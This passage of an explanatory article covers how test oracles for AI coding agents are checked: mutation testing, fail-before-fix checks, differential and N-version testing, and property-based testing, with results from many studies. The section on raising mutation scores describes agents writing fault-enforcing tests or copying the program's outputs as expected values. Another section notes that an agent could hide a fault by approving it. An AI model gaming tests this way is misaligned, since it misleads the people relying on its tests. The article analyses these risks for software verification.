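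Two mutants illustrate the gaps in the agents' tests. One application searches code for patterns and has to accept several files at once, but the mutant ignored the second file. Sol tested the command with only one file and missed the fault, while Opus tested it with two and caught it. Another program should have produced a command-completion script for a shell called Elvish, but the mutant produced one for Zsh, a different shell. Opus's test did request an Elvish script, but it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

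These agents had unusually good specifications. The median length was about 5,600 words, and the researchers revised each specification until it caused fewer than 5% of the failures in trial tests. A shared misreading was therefore unlikely. When the researchers gave Sol the developers' own documentation instead, on 30 applications, the share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Ordinary requests to coding agents are probably more like that documentation.

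Even a small share of invalid tests can matter in practice. Opus had the best rate, with 3.9% of its tests failing on the reference. In a set of 600 tests, that would be about 23 tests that reject the reference program. TestSuiteBench can remove them because it has a trusted program to run them on, but an agent writing new software usually has nothing of the kind. (The benchmark also treats the reference as correct by definition, so any bugs in it count as right answers.)

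### Meta's targeted mutants

Most mutation operators make the same kinds of change everywhere, whether or not anyone cares about the result. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a tool called ACH, for Automated Compliance Hardener, that makes mutants for one particular concern. Meta used it to look for gaps in its privacy tests. ACH works roughly as follows:

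1. An engineer supplies a description of the concern, such as a past privacy bug.
2. A language model adds a similar bug to an existing piece of code.
3. If the existing tests miss the bug, another prompt asks a model whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If the model thinks it is not, a further prompt asks for a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.
5. ACH runs the test on both versions and keeps it only if it behaves that way.

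Between October and December 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 Android classes. ACH produced 571 new tests, 277 of which ran only lines that the existing tests already covered. A tool that kept only tests that increased line coverage would have discarded those 277, even though each one catches a fault that all the existing tests miss.

Engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. The rate was about 90% at Messenger and about 55% at WhatsApp, and Foster and colleagues attribute the difference to team culture. The engineers rated 36% of the tests as relevant to privacy and accepted many others because they covered awkward cases or new code. Acceptance therefore shows that engineers found the tests useful, but not that the tests found existing bugs. ACH was not designed to find existing bugs. Its prompt calls the current code the "original correct class", and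 ACH discards any test that fails on that code.

ACH also had trouble with equivalent mutants. The researchers examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 93 differed from the original only in their comments. One had a comment about introducing a bug, but its code was unchanged. After the researchers stripped out added comments and discarded mutants identical to the original, 95% of the mutants that ACH classed as equivalent really were, and it caught 96% of the equivalent ones.

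Meta (2026) has since turned to tests for individual code changes, arguing that agents have sped up development and that testing has to keep pace. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* describes a method that starts from the code before the change. A model infers what the change is meant to do, lists ways it could go wrong, and turns each risk into a mutant of the old code. It then writes tests that pass on the old code and kill the mutants, and the system runs these tests on the real change. Of 811 tests generated this way, 52 (6.4%) failed on the change, compared with 0.8% of the tests that ACH generated without information about the change.

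Such a failure shows only that the change altered the program's behaviour, which may be what its author wanted. After filtering the failures, the team asked 41 engineers whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight said it was a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 reports were false alarms, but each took only a few minutes to dismiss. The old code serves as a partial reference, and an engineer makes the final judgement. This works well for behaviour that should stay the same, but a new feature has no earlier version to compare with.

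### Does a new test fail without the fix?

A simpler check uses the same idea with a single real fault. When an agent fixes a bug and writes a test for it, the test should fail on the code before the fix and pass after it. The agent can undo the fix, run the new test, and put the fix back. This usually takes one extra test run, and it exposes tests that never reach the changed code or check too little to detect the bug.

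Suppose the discount program contains the typo 0.09 instead of 0.9. A test that checks that price(200) equals 180 fails before the fix, when the program returns 18, and passes afterwards. A test that only checks that price(200) is less than 200 passes both times, so it does not catch the typo.

The test also has to fail for the right reason. It might fail on the old code because a file is missing or a function did not exist yet. Just and colleagues inspected such failures by hand when they collected their faults. They began with 836 apparent bug fixes that they could compile, but only 437 came with a test that failed because of the fault and passed once it was gone. Some of the others had changed only tests, settings or documentation. For a new feature, almost any test fails on the old code, so this check is not very informative, and it makes more sense to run the test on a stub.

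A wrong fix can pass this check as easily as a right one. Suppose the shop already has the correct program, `total > 100`, and a customer complains about paying full price on a $100 order. The agent treats the complaint as a bug report, changes the condition to `total >= 100`, and writes a test that asserts that price(100) is 90. The test fails on the correct old code and passes on the new code, so the wrong fix passes the check.

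### What happens when an agent has to raise the score?

In some systems, the agent's task is to improve a mutation score. In *Testuary* (2026), a tool for generating tests, the agent sees which mutants survive, edits the tests, runs them again and measures the new score. Testuary always keeps the best version so far in which every test passes.

This is sensible if the program is correct. Suppose the agent has written the faulty discount program but has tested only $50 and $200. Testuary would report that the mutant `total > 100` survives. The two programs differ only at $100, where the agent's program returns 90 and the mutant returns 100. To kill the mutant, a test has to accept a result of 90 and reject 100. If the agent rereads the shop's rule and writes the correct test, price(100) = 100, that test fails on the current program, so the new tests cannot replace the old ones. Unless the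 agent fixes the program first, it can raise its score on this mutant only by writing a fault-enforcing test.

An agent could even get a high score without judging which prices are correct. It could run its program on every total from 0 to 1,000 and record the results as the expected outputs. All 1,001 tests would pass, and they would kill every mutant that changes a price in that range, but they would also reject the correct program.

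It is not clear how often agents do this under pressure to raise a score. The model that Charoosaei and colleagues studied wrote many fault-enforcing tests when the researchers asked only for a passing test that ran the changed lines. Asking an agent to kill mutants would probably produce more of these tests, because it pushes the agent towards inputs where slightly different programs give different outputs, and a small fault often shows on those inputs.

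The danger comes from letting the program supply the expected outputs. The agent can still use surviving mutants to choose inputs, as long as the expected outputs come from somewhere else. When the mutant `total > 100` survives, the agent could ask the shop what an order of exactly $100 should cost. If the shop answers $100, the agent has found its mistake.

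## Does comparing several versions expose errors?

A tester who doesn't know the correct output can compare a program's output with that of a second program meant to do the same thing. If the outputs differ for the same input, at least one of the programs is wrong. But programs written from the same specification often contain the same mistakes, whether people or language models wrote them. Agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right, unless there is already a good reason to trust one of them.

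### How differential testing works

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described how engineers at the computer maker Digital used differential testing on C compilers, which translate programs written in the language C into instructions that a machine can run. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A generator writes a random C program.
2. Several compilers translate it, and each translated program runs.
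3. If all the outputs match, the system discards the test.
4. If the outputs differ, or the compiler under test crashes, the system saves the test. A person then shortens it and works out whether that compiler is at fault.

One compiler crashed on the number `1E1000`, and another rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`. Random generation produces inputs that an engineer might never think of, and running millions of tests is practical if a person only has to look at the few whose results differ.

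Two correct compilers can also produce different results from the same program, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. McKeeman's system therefore reran each suspicious program with extra checks and discarded any that did something the standard leaves undefined, such as shifting a number by more bits than it contains.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*N-version programming* builds the comparison into the finished product. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in 1978, but N versions cost about N times as much as one, and interest faded outside safety-critical systems. People are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

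Comparing versions can also serve as an oracle. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a common proposal for testing critical software: write two versions, run both on many inputs, and accept the output whenever they agree. Anyone who trusts a program because two agents produced matching versions relies on the same argument. It works only if the two versions rarely give the same wrong output for the same input. Engineers usually made the stronger assumption that versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested.

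Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. It produced 241 true-or-false results, and a version failed a test if any of these differed from those of a reference implementation. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

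Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. In one case, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. The fault made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. So even a clear specification does not prevent shared mistakes, because some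 parts of a problem are harder than others.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three former students criticised the experiment for several years. They blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance.

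In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a vote compares outputs and so depends on whether versions fail on the same inputs. In their own experiment, versions had often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The Los Angeles group had not tested for independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) did, in a NASA study of 20 versions written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent. Their co-authors included Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly.

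Knight and Leveson make the stronger argument about independence. They claimed only that the independence assumption failed for this one problem, and they accepted that small programs written by students may not represent industrial software. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson also mention a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same errors as people who write programs. A misreading shared by a coding agent's code and tests is an extreme case of this, because the same model writes both.

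### Why separate work does not make failures independent

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that whenever some inputs are harder than others, we should expect programs to fail together, even if their programmers never spoke to each other.

Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and let p be the average of q(x) over all the inputs that the program will receive. Choose two versions separately. On a particular input x, both fail with probability q(x) × q(x), because the choices are independent. To get the overall probability, average this over the inputs:

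Pr(both fail) = E[q(X)²] = p² + Var(q(X)).

The last step uses the definition of variance, Var(q) = E[q²] − (E[q])². If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability p². Variance is never negative, so they fail together at least that often, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

The table shows three ways in which versions could have the same average failure rate, p = 5%.

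| How the failures are spread | Variance of q | Both versions fail | Share of one version's failures that the other has too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 5% chance of failure | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| A tenth of inputs have a 50% chance, the rest none | 0.0225 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Every version fails on the same 5% of inputs | 0.0475 | 5% | 100% |

The versions are equally reliable in all three rows, so knowing how often each one fails does not reveal how much a comparison is worth. (The last column slightly overstates the problem for differential testing. Two versions can both be wrong but give different outputs, and the comparison would still notice.)

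The formula describes an average over all the pairs of versions that someone might choose. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a particular pair can fail together less often than independent versions would if the two fail on different inputs, so picking versions that complement each other can help.

For language models, q(x) can be the probability that a program sampled from the model fails on x. If most samples implement the same misreading of a sentence, q(x) is close to 1 on the inputs the misreading affects. Nearly all the programs will fail on those inputs, even if the model wrote each one in a fresh conversation with no access to the others.

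### What disagreement between samples proves

Disagreement gives firmer information than agreement. Suppose that a model writes two programs, A and B, for the same task in separate conversations, and that each input has only one correct output. Let e be the probability that such a program is wrong on a random input, and let d be the probability that A and B give different outputs. Whenever they differ, A is wrong or B is wrong, or both are. The probability of this is at most the sum of the two individual probabilities, so

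d ≤ Pr(A is wrong) + Pr(B is wrong) = 2e, and therefore e ≥ d/2.

If the two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's error rate on that task is at least 5%. But disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate. If the programs never disagree, the rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because they could make the same mistakes.

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) calls d the model's *incoherence* and uses it to find errors without an oracle. The researchers tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 hand-checked problems from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers compared randomly chosen pairs on 1,000 generated inputs. They used the reference implementations only to check how well incoherence detected errors.

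A model's programs disagreed with each other on 69% of the MBPP problems and 66% of the HumanEval problems where the model made any error. If only one output is correct, a disagreement always means that at least one program is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one.

On the remaining third, the programs were wrong but showed no disagreement. Across the MBPP problems with no disagreement, the average error rate was 19%, compared with 30% for all MBPP problems. For HumanEval, the rates were 5% and 11%. Some of these errors may be due to ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference implementations, which Valentin and colleagues mention as risks. But ambiguous descriptions are also likely to produce shared misreadings, and real requests to agents are often ambiguous.

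Comparing more samples exposes more errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per problem revealed 40% of the faulty problems, comparing ten revealed 72%, and comparing fifty revealed 81%. Making the model's output more random raised detection from 54% to 81%, perhaps partly because it added errors that vary from sample to sample and are therefore easy to detect.

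An earlier method, CodeT (2022), had a model write many programs and tests for the same task. It grouped programs that passed the same tests and preferred large groups that passed many tests. This filters out occasional mistakes, but if most of the programs and most of the tests share a misreading of the task, the method will choose a program that has it.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

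Using a different model for the second version should help, since the models had different training. Recent experiments suggest that it helps somewhat.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. The systems included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and the languages were Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

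| | Students (1986) | Agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 130 | 115 |

The agents' programs were better on the whole, but they also failed together much more often than they would by chance. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

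The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues also had all 17,296 possible groups of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, the worst program accounts for more than half of the original average, and the mistakes that only it makes are easy to outvote. The shared mistake is harder to outvote, and the worst group still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because of the circle.

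*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. It included only programs that passed three basic tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁ × F₂ / T failures. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests should share 0.8 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, rising to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

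Majority votes among three or five programs achieved only about 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and about 25% when all the programs came from one model. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so using different models works better than changing the prompt.

The expected number of shared failures in this study assumes that every test is equally hard, so some of the excess over that number reflects hard tests rather than similarity between models. This makes little difference to anyone relying on a vote, because in Eckhardt and Lee's formula correlated failures come from hard inputs. A more important limitation is that most of the twelve models were small or old. The study also counts a failure as shared even when two programs give different wrong outputs, and comparing the outputs directly would catch those failures.

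It isn't clear whether better models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, two models chose the same wrong answer more often the more accurate they were. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture also shared more errors. These results might not apply to programs, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, one of which may be more tempting than the rest. On calculation problems, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations from about 0.38 to 0.65 between the answer patterns of five models.

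*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) is more encouraging, reporting that different models tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. But Knight and Leveson found that different bugs can still cause failures on the same inputs. The evidence favours using another developer's model for the second version, and perhaps for the tester, but it does not justify treating agreement between the models as independent confirmation.

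### Comparing versions of the discount program

Comparing versions of a program can expose an error only when their outputs differ. In the discount example, the agent's program gives 10% off at $100, but the shop wants the discount to start above $100. If a second agent misreads the rule in the same way, the two programs give the same price for every total, and no test will reveal a difference. The same happens if one agent writes both versions and repeats the bug.

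If the second version is correct, the two differ only at $100. A tester who draws 1,000 whole-dollar totals at random from 1 to 1,000 will include $100 with probability

1 − (999/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If totals are whole dollars up to $1,000, it takes about 3,000 random draws to have a 95% chance of including exactly $100. Trying each total once takes only 1,000 runs and is certain to include it. If totals could include cents, there would be 100,000 possible values, and 1,000 random draws would include exactly $100 only 1% of the time. Trying the numbers that appear in the code or the specification, along with their neighbours, is much more efficient. Inputs that kill mutants are also good candidates.

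Even if the tester does include $100, comparing versions is less likely to expose a misreading that many agents share. If 10% of agents misread the rule, a second agent will expose the first one's misreading nine times in ten. If 80% misread it, the second agent will expose it only two times in ten.

When one program returns $90 and the other $100, the tester must still find out which is right. A third version could break the tie, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that voting makes a wrong answer more likely on any input where a version is more likely than not to fail. If 60% of agents misread the rule, a vote among three gives the wrong price at $100 with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%. As with a surviving mutant, it would be better to ask the shop, and the disagreement already shows which total to ask about.

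### When one version is already trusted

Comparison is much more useful if one of the programs was reliable before the agent started work. The clearest case is a migration, in which an agent rewrites existing software in another language or for another platform and the behaviour should stay the same. The expected output is then whatever the old program returns (in the earlier notation, o = P_old(x) instead of S'(x)), so it doesn't depend on how the agent reads the specification.

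McKeeman recommended differential testing for replacing old software. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a system on the same input. Osmani (2026) recommends it for large migrations by coding agents in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. Osmani advises using random inputs or a sample of real production traffic, ignoring irrelevant differences such as spacing, and keeping a list of approved changes for cases where the new system should behave differently. It seems wise for a person to control that list, because an agent could otherwise hide a real fault by approving it.

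A known-good fix can also serve as the reference. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects. An agent reads an issue's description and writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, which must pass the developers' tests. Each task also comes with a *gold patch*, the fix that the developers made.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the gold patches to re-examine agents' patches that had already passed the original tests. GPT-4o wrote additional tests for each issue, and the system ran them on the code once with the gold patch and once with the agent's patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak. One issue in the plotting library seaborn asked for a function to handle missing data in its inputs x and y. The original test removed data from both inputs, and an agent's patch passed it. The same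 patch raised an error when a new test removed data only from x.

The researchers also found that the benchmark's program for reading test logs sometimes missed results, so they fixed it. The table shows the results for two subsets of SWE-bench.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with tests that proved too weak | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong patches exposed by new tests | 170 | 92 |
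| Wrong patches exposed by the repaired log reader | 64 | 79 |
| All wrong patches, without double counting | 176 | 169 |

In total, the benchmark had accepted 345 wrong patches. On the tasks with weak tests, the new tests rejected 28% of the accepted patches in Lite and 16% in Verified. Yu and colleagues calculated these rates only for tasks where they had already found a problem, so the rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. The corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one. Ninety-three professional developers had reviewed the tasks for Verified but missed the gaps in the tests for these 26.

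Here a language model wrote the new tests, but the developers' fix and two human reviewers determined which behaviour was right. This was possible only because someone had already solved each issue. An agent working on an open issue has no such fix to compare with.

A trusted program also passes on its faults. Suppose the shop's old checkout program wrongly uses `total >= 100`, and an agent's rewrite correctly uses `total > 100`. The comparison reports a difference at $100. If the agent is told to remove every difference, it will copy the old fault into the new program. Keeping the old behaviour is sometimes the right choice, for example if customers expect a discount at $100, but the shop should make that decision.

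New features have no reference. If the shop decides to give returning customers a further 5% off, a comparison with the old program can show that prices for new customers have not changed, but it cannot settle whether someone who cancelled their only previous order counts as a returning customer.

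## Can relations between outputs replace known answers?

A new feature has no reference implementation, but its outputs may still have to satisfy known relations. A tester can check whether two outputs satisfy a relation without knowing the correct value of either. This often exposes faults that ordinary tests miss. But a relation is a claim about what the program should do, so an agent that misreads the specification can write the same mistake into the relation.

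### How metamorphic testing works

T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. The usual example is a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 1.234, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every angle x in radians, so the program should return the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen co-wrote, define a *metamorphic relation* as a necessary property of the intended function that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. The tester starts with one or more *source inputs* and constructs *follow-up inputs* from them, sometimes using the source outputs too. For the sine program, the steps are:

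1. Choose a source input, such as 1.234.
2. Calculate the follow-up input, π − 1.234, which is about 1.908.
3. Run the program on both.
4. Check that the outputs are equal, allowing for rounding.

A computer can repeat this check for millions of angles. The check would quickly expose a program that treats x as degrees, which returns about 0.022 for 1.234 and 0.033 for 1.908.

However, a program that returns 2 sin x also satisfies the relation, and so does one that always returns 0. Adding the relation sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 rules out both programs, but one that returns −sin x satisfies both relations and has the wrong sign almost everywhere. One known answer, sin(π/2) = 1, rules it out. Relations are therefore most useful alongside a few known answers.

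### Properties and generators

A *property-based test* checks a general statement on many inputs. A *generator* produces the inputs, and an oracle checks the statement for each one. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, Hypothesis searches for a smaller input that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

The statement can be a metamorphic relation or a condition on a single output. An *invariant* is a condition that every output must meet, for example that a sorting function returns its numbers in ascending order. A function that loses half the numbers can still meet this condition, so a good test also checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

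A *round-trip* property requires that one operation undoes another. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original file. Testing this property can catch many faults in either operation, but it misses mistakes that cancel out. Suppose an agent misreads a date format and writes code that swaps the day and month when both saving and loading dates. 3 April comes back as 3 April, and the test passes, but another program that uses the format correctly will read the saved date as 4 March.

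### What a violated relation proves

Suppose the specification S requires a relation to hold for every pair of valid inputs x₁ and x₂. If the program P violates that relation for some pair, at least one of the outputs P(x₁) and P(x₂) must differ from the correct output given by S, but the test does not show which.

This argument fails if S does not require the relation. For example, the shop gives 10% off orders over $100, so an order of $100 costs $100 and an order of $101 costs $90.90. The correct program therefore violates the seemingly obvious relation that a larger order should never cost less than a smaller one. The shop may want to know about this oddity, but it comes from the pricing rule, not from a fault in the program.

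A satisfied relation proves much less than a violated one, because it rules out only the programs that would have violated it on the tested inputs.

### Doubling an order

The discount program shows how a misreading gets into a relation. If an order already qualifies for the discount, doubling it should double the price, so price(2t) = 2 × price(t). The relation can't apply to every total, because doubling can take an order across the threshold: an order of $60 costs $60, but an order of $120 costs $108. An agent that takes "over $100" to mean "at least $100" would therefore start at $100:

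```
@given(st.integers(min_value=100, max_value=1000))
def test_doubling(t):
    assert price(2 * t) == 2 * price(t)
```

The generator in the first line draws whole-dollar totals from 100 to 1,000. The agent's faulty program passes at every total in this range. At t = 100, it charges $90 for the single order and $180 for the double one. The correct program charges $100 and $180, so it fails the test.

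The result depends entirely on the range of t, as the table shows.

| Totals for which the relation is stated | Faulty program (`total >= 100`) | Correct program (`total > 100`) |
|---|---|---|
| t ≥ 100 | Passes | Fails at t = 100 |
| t > 100 | Passes | Passes |
| t ≤ 50 | Fails at t = 50 | Passes |
| t < 50 | Passes | Passes |

The version for t ≤ 50 catches the fault, because doubling $50 gives exactly $100, where the faulty program wrongly applies the discount. But to include t = 50, the tester has to know that a $100 order is charged full price. An agent with the misreading would stop at $49, where both programs pass.

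The same thing happens with any relation the agent derives from its own reading, S'. A program that follows S' always satisfies such a relation, and if the correct program violates it, the test is a false oracle.

*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025) argues more optimistically that properties are often simpler to state than exact outputs, and can therefore break a "cycle of self-deception" in which the tests share the code's flaws. This is plausible for slips in the code or in calculating expected outputs, because the agent does not have to work out an expected output for each input or copy one from the program. It is less plausible for misreadings, which a property can expose only if it comes from somewhere other than the sentence the agent misread, such as mathematics or a separate part of the documentation.

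Even for slips, a relation can miss an error that a known answer would catch. A program that multiplies by 0.09 instead of 0.9 still satisfies the doubling relation, but it fails the test price(200) = 180.

### Do generated properties find faults that other tests miss?

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (ICML 2026), Holloway, Wang and colleagues had language models write property-based tests for programs that had already passed ordinary unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 had written the programs to solve problems from the HumanEval and MBPP+ benchmarks. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a generated property. Among the MBPP+ programs that had also passed a further set of held-out tests, between 3.6% and 7.4% still failed a property.

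Some of the properties may have been wrong, so these are not rates of faulty programs. But at least some of the failures exposed real faults. Of the failures the researchers checked by hand, 26% revealed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. Properties can reveal such bugs because they do not depend on the reference solution.

A model might write more lenient properties for its own programs than for those of other models. Holloway and colleagues checked this by having different models write properties for each other's programs in a round-robin, and concluded that such a bias did not explain the failure rates. This suggests that a model can usefully test its own code with properties. It doesn't show that models avoid shared misreadings, since two models that misunderstand a problem in the same way will write the same wrong property, whichever one wrote the program. When agents from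 different developers repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment, they made the same geometrical mistake.

Generated properties can also be incomplete. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) found that properties extracted with two older open models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, missed 9% to 13% of the constraints in the problems. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues warn that weak properties give a false sense of security. In their method, a second agent tries to write an incorrect program that satisfies the property. If it succeeds, the property is incomplete. For the doubling relation, the program that multiplies by 0.09 would be such a counterexample. This resembles mutation testing, except that the agent looks specifically for changes that the test will miss. The agent still needs a way to know that its program is incorrect, which is itself an oracle problem.

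### Anthropic's property-testing agent

The largest early trial of an agent that writes properties used existing Python packages. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to read a module, propose properties, write Hypothesis tests for them and run the tests. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether it had found a bug or written a bad test, and then write a bug report or revise the test.

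The prompt limited the agent to properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it. The agent also had to check that passing tests were meaningful. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages, including NumPy, pandas and part of Python's standard library. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Claude scored all the reports, and two researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for valid bugs runs from 42% to 70%. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases, so some of the properties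 were hard to judge even for people who could read the code.

A stricter scoring rubric helped a good deal. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 were valid.

Maaz and colleagues reported five bugs to the packages' maintainers:

| Package | Property the agent tested | What the program did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Samples from the Wald distribution are never negative | Sometimes returned negative numbers | Patch merged |
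| AWS Lambda Powertools | The pieces of a split dictionary can be put back together | Returned the first piece repeatedly | Patch merged |
| Tokenizers | The function returns a valid colour code | Left out a closing parenthesis | Patch merged |
| CloudFormation CLI Java plugin | Different inputs have different hashes | Gave every list the same hash | Patch submitted |
| python-dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | Returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar | Maintainers said this was intended |

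The NumPy property is a good example of an independent oracle. The agent knew from mathematics that the Wald distribution has no negative values, so it did not need to trust the code. But the agent's proposed fix was wrong. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues explain in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that they traced the error to an unstable calculation and wrote the patch themselves.

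The hash property is not strictly required, since two different inputs are allowed to have the same hash. It exposed a real bug anyway, because the program gave the same hash to every list. The Easter property failed because the function was using a different calendar, even though the property sounds safer than the hash one. The agent also assumed from its name that the `LookupDict` class in the requests library should behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was not meant to.

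Other people wrote all of this code, so its documentation and the code that uses it gave the agent independent evidence of the intended behaviour. An agent that has just written a new feature may also have written the feature's documentation and all the code that calls the feature. If it then bases its tests only on what it wrote, it could repeat its own misreading of the intended behaviour.

### Larger programs and a newer model

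In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC and Clang compilers, and the PyTorch neural network library. They changed only the 32 lines of the prompt on how to find and read the target program.

About 21% of the resulting tests mainly checked a metamorphic relation, and another 3.5% checked a round trip. Some relations came straight from the manual. In cronie, a job scheduler, a line beginning `@weekly` should have the same effect as one beginning `0 0 * * 0`. Others applied to outputs with no single correct value. A language model server can give many acceptable answers to a prompt, but under the settings tested, the answer should not depend on whether the server is also handling other requests.

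The tests failed in 627 distinct ways. Two researchers examined 30 of these failures, chosen at random, and judged only 9 of them (30%) to be real faults. In a separate and longer search for bugs, an AI agent discarded failures that it considered false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. The results were much better:

- The researchers reported 180 bugs.
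- Maintainers confirmed 109 and rejected 3. The other 68 were still awaiting a decision.
- Of the 109 confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and maintainers had fixed 23 of those. Other people had independently reported the remaining 44.

Maintainers accepted 97% of the reports they had decided on, although only about 30% of the raw failures in the earlier sample were real. Much of the reports' reliability seems to come from the filtering. The filter may also have discarded real bugs, since nobody reviewed the failures the AI agent threw out.

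Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. In the other 156, the program returned a wrong result, so a tool that detects only crashes would have missed them. The property came mainly from the documentation in 78% of the tests and mainly from the code in 14%. This is encouraging given the evidence that models copy expected outputs from faulty code, though here too other people had written both the documentation and the programs.

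### How many model-written relations are valid?

*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It covers *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and usually looks only for crashes. Of 1,068 existing test programs for fuzzing, 81% never checked whether the library under test returned the right results. The researchers asked three models to supply metamorphic relations for ten widely used C and C++ libraries.

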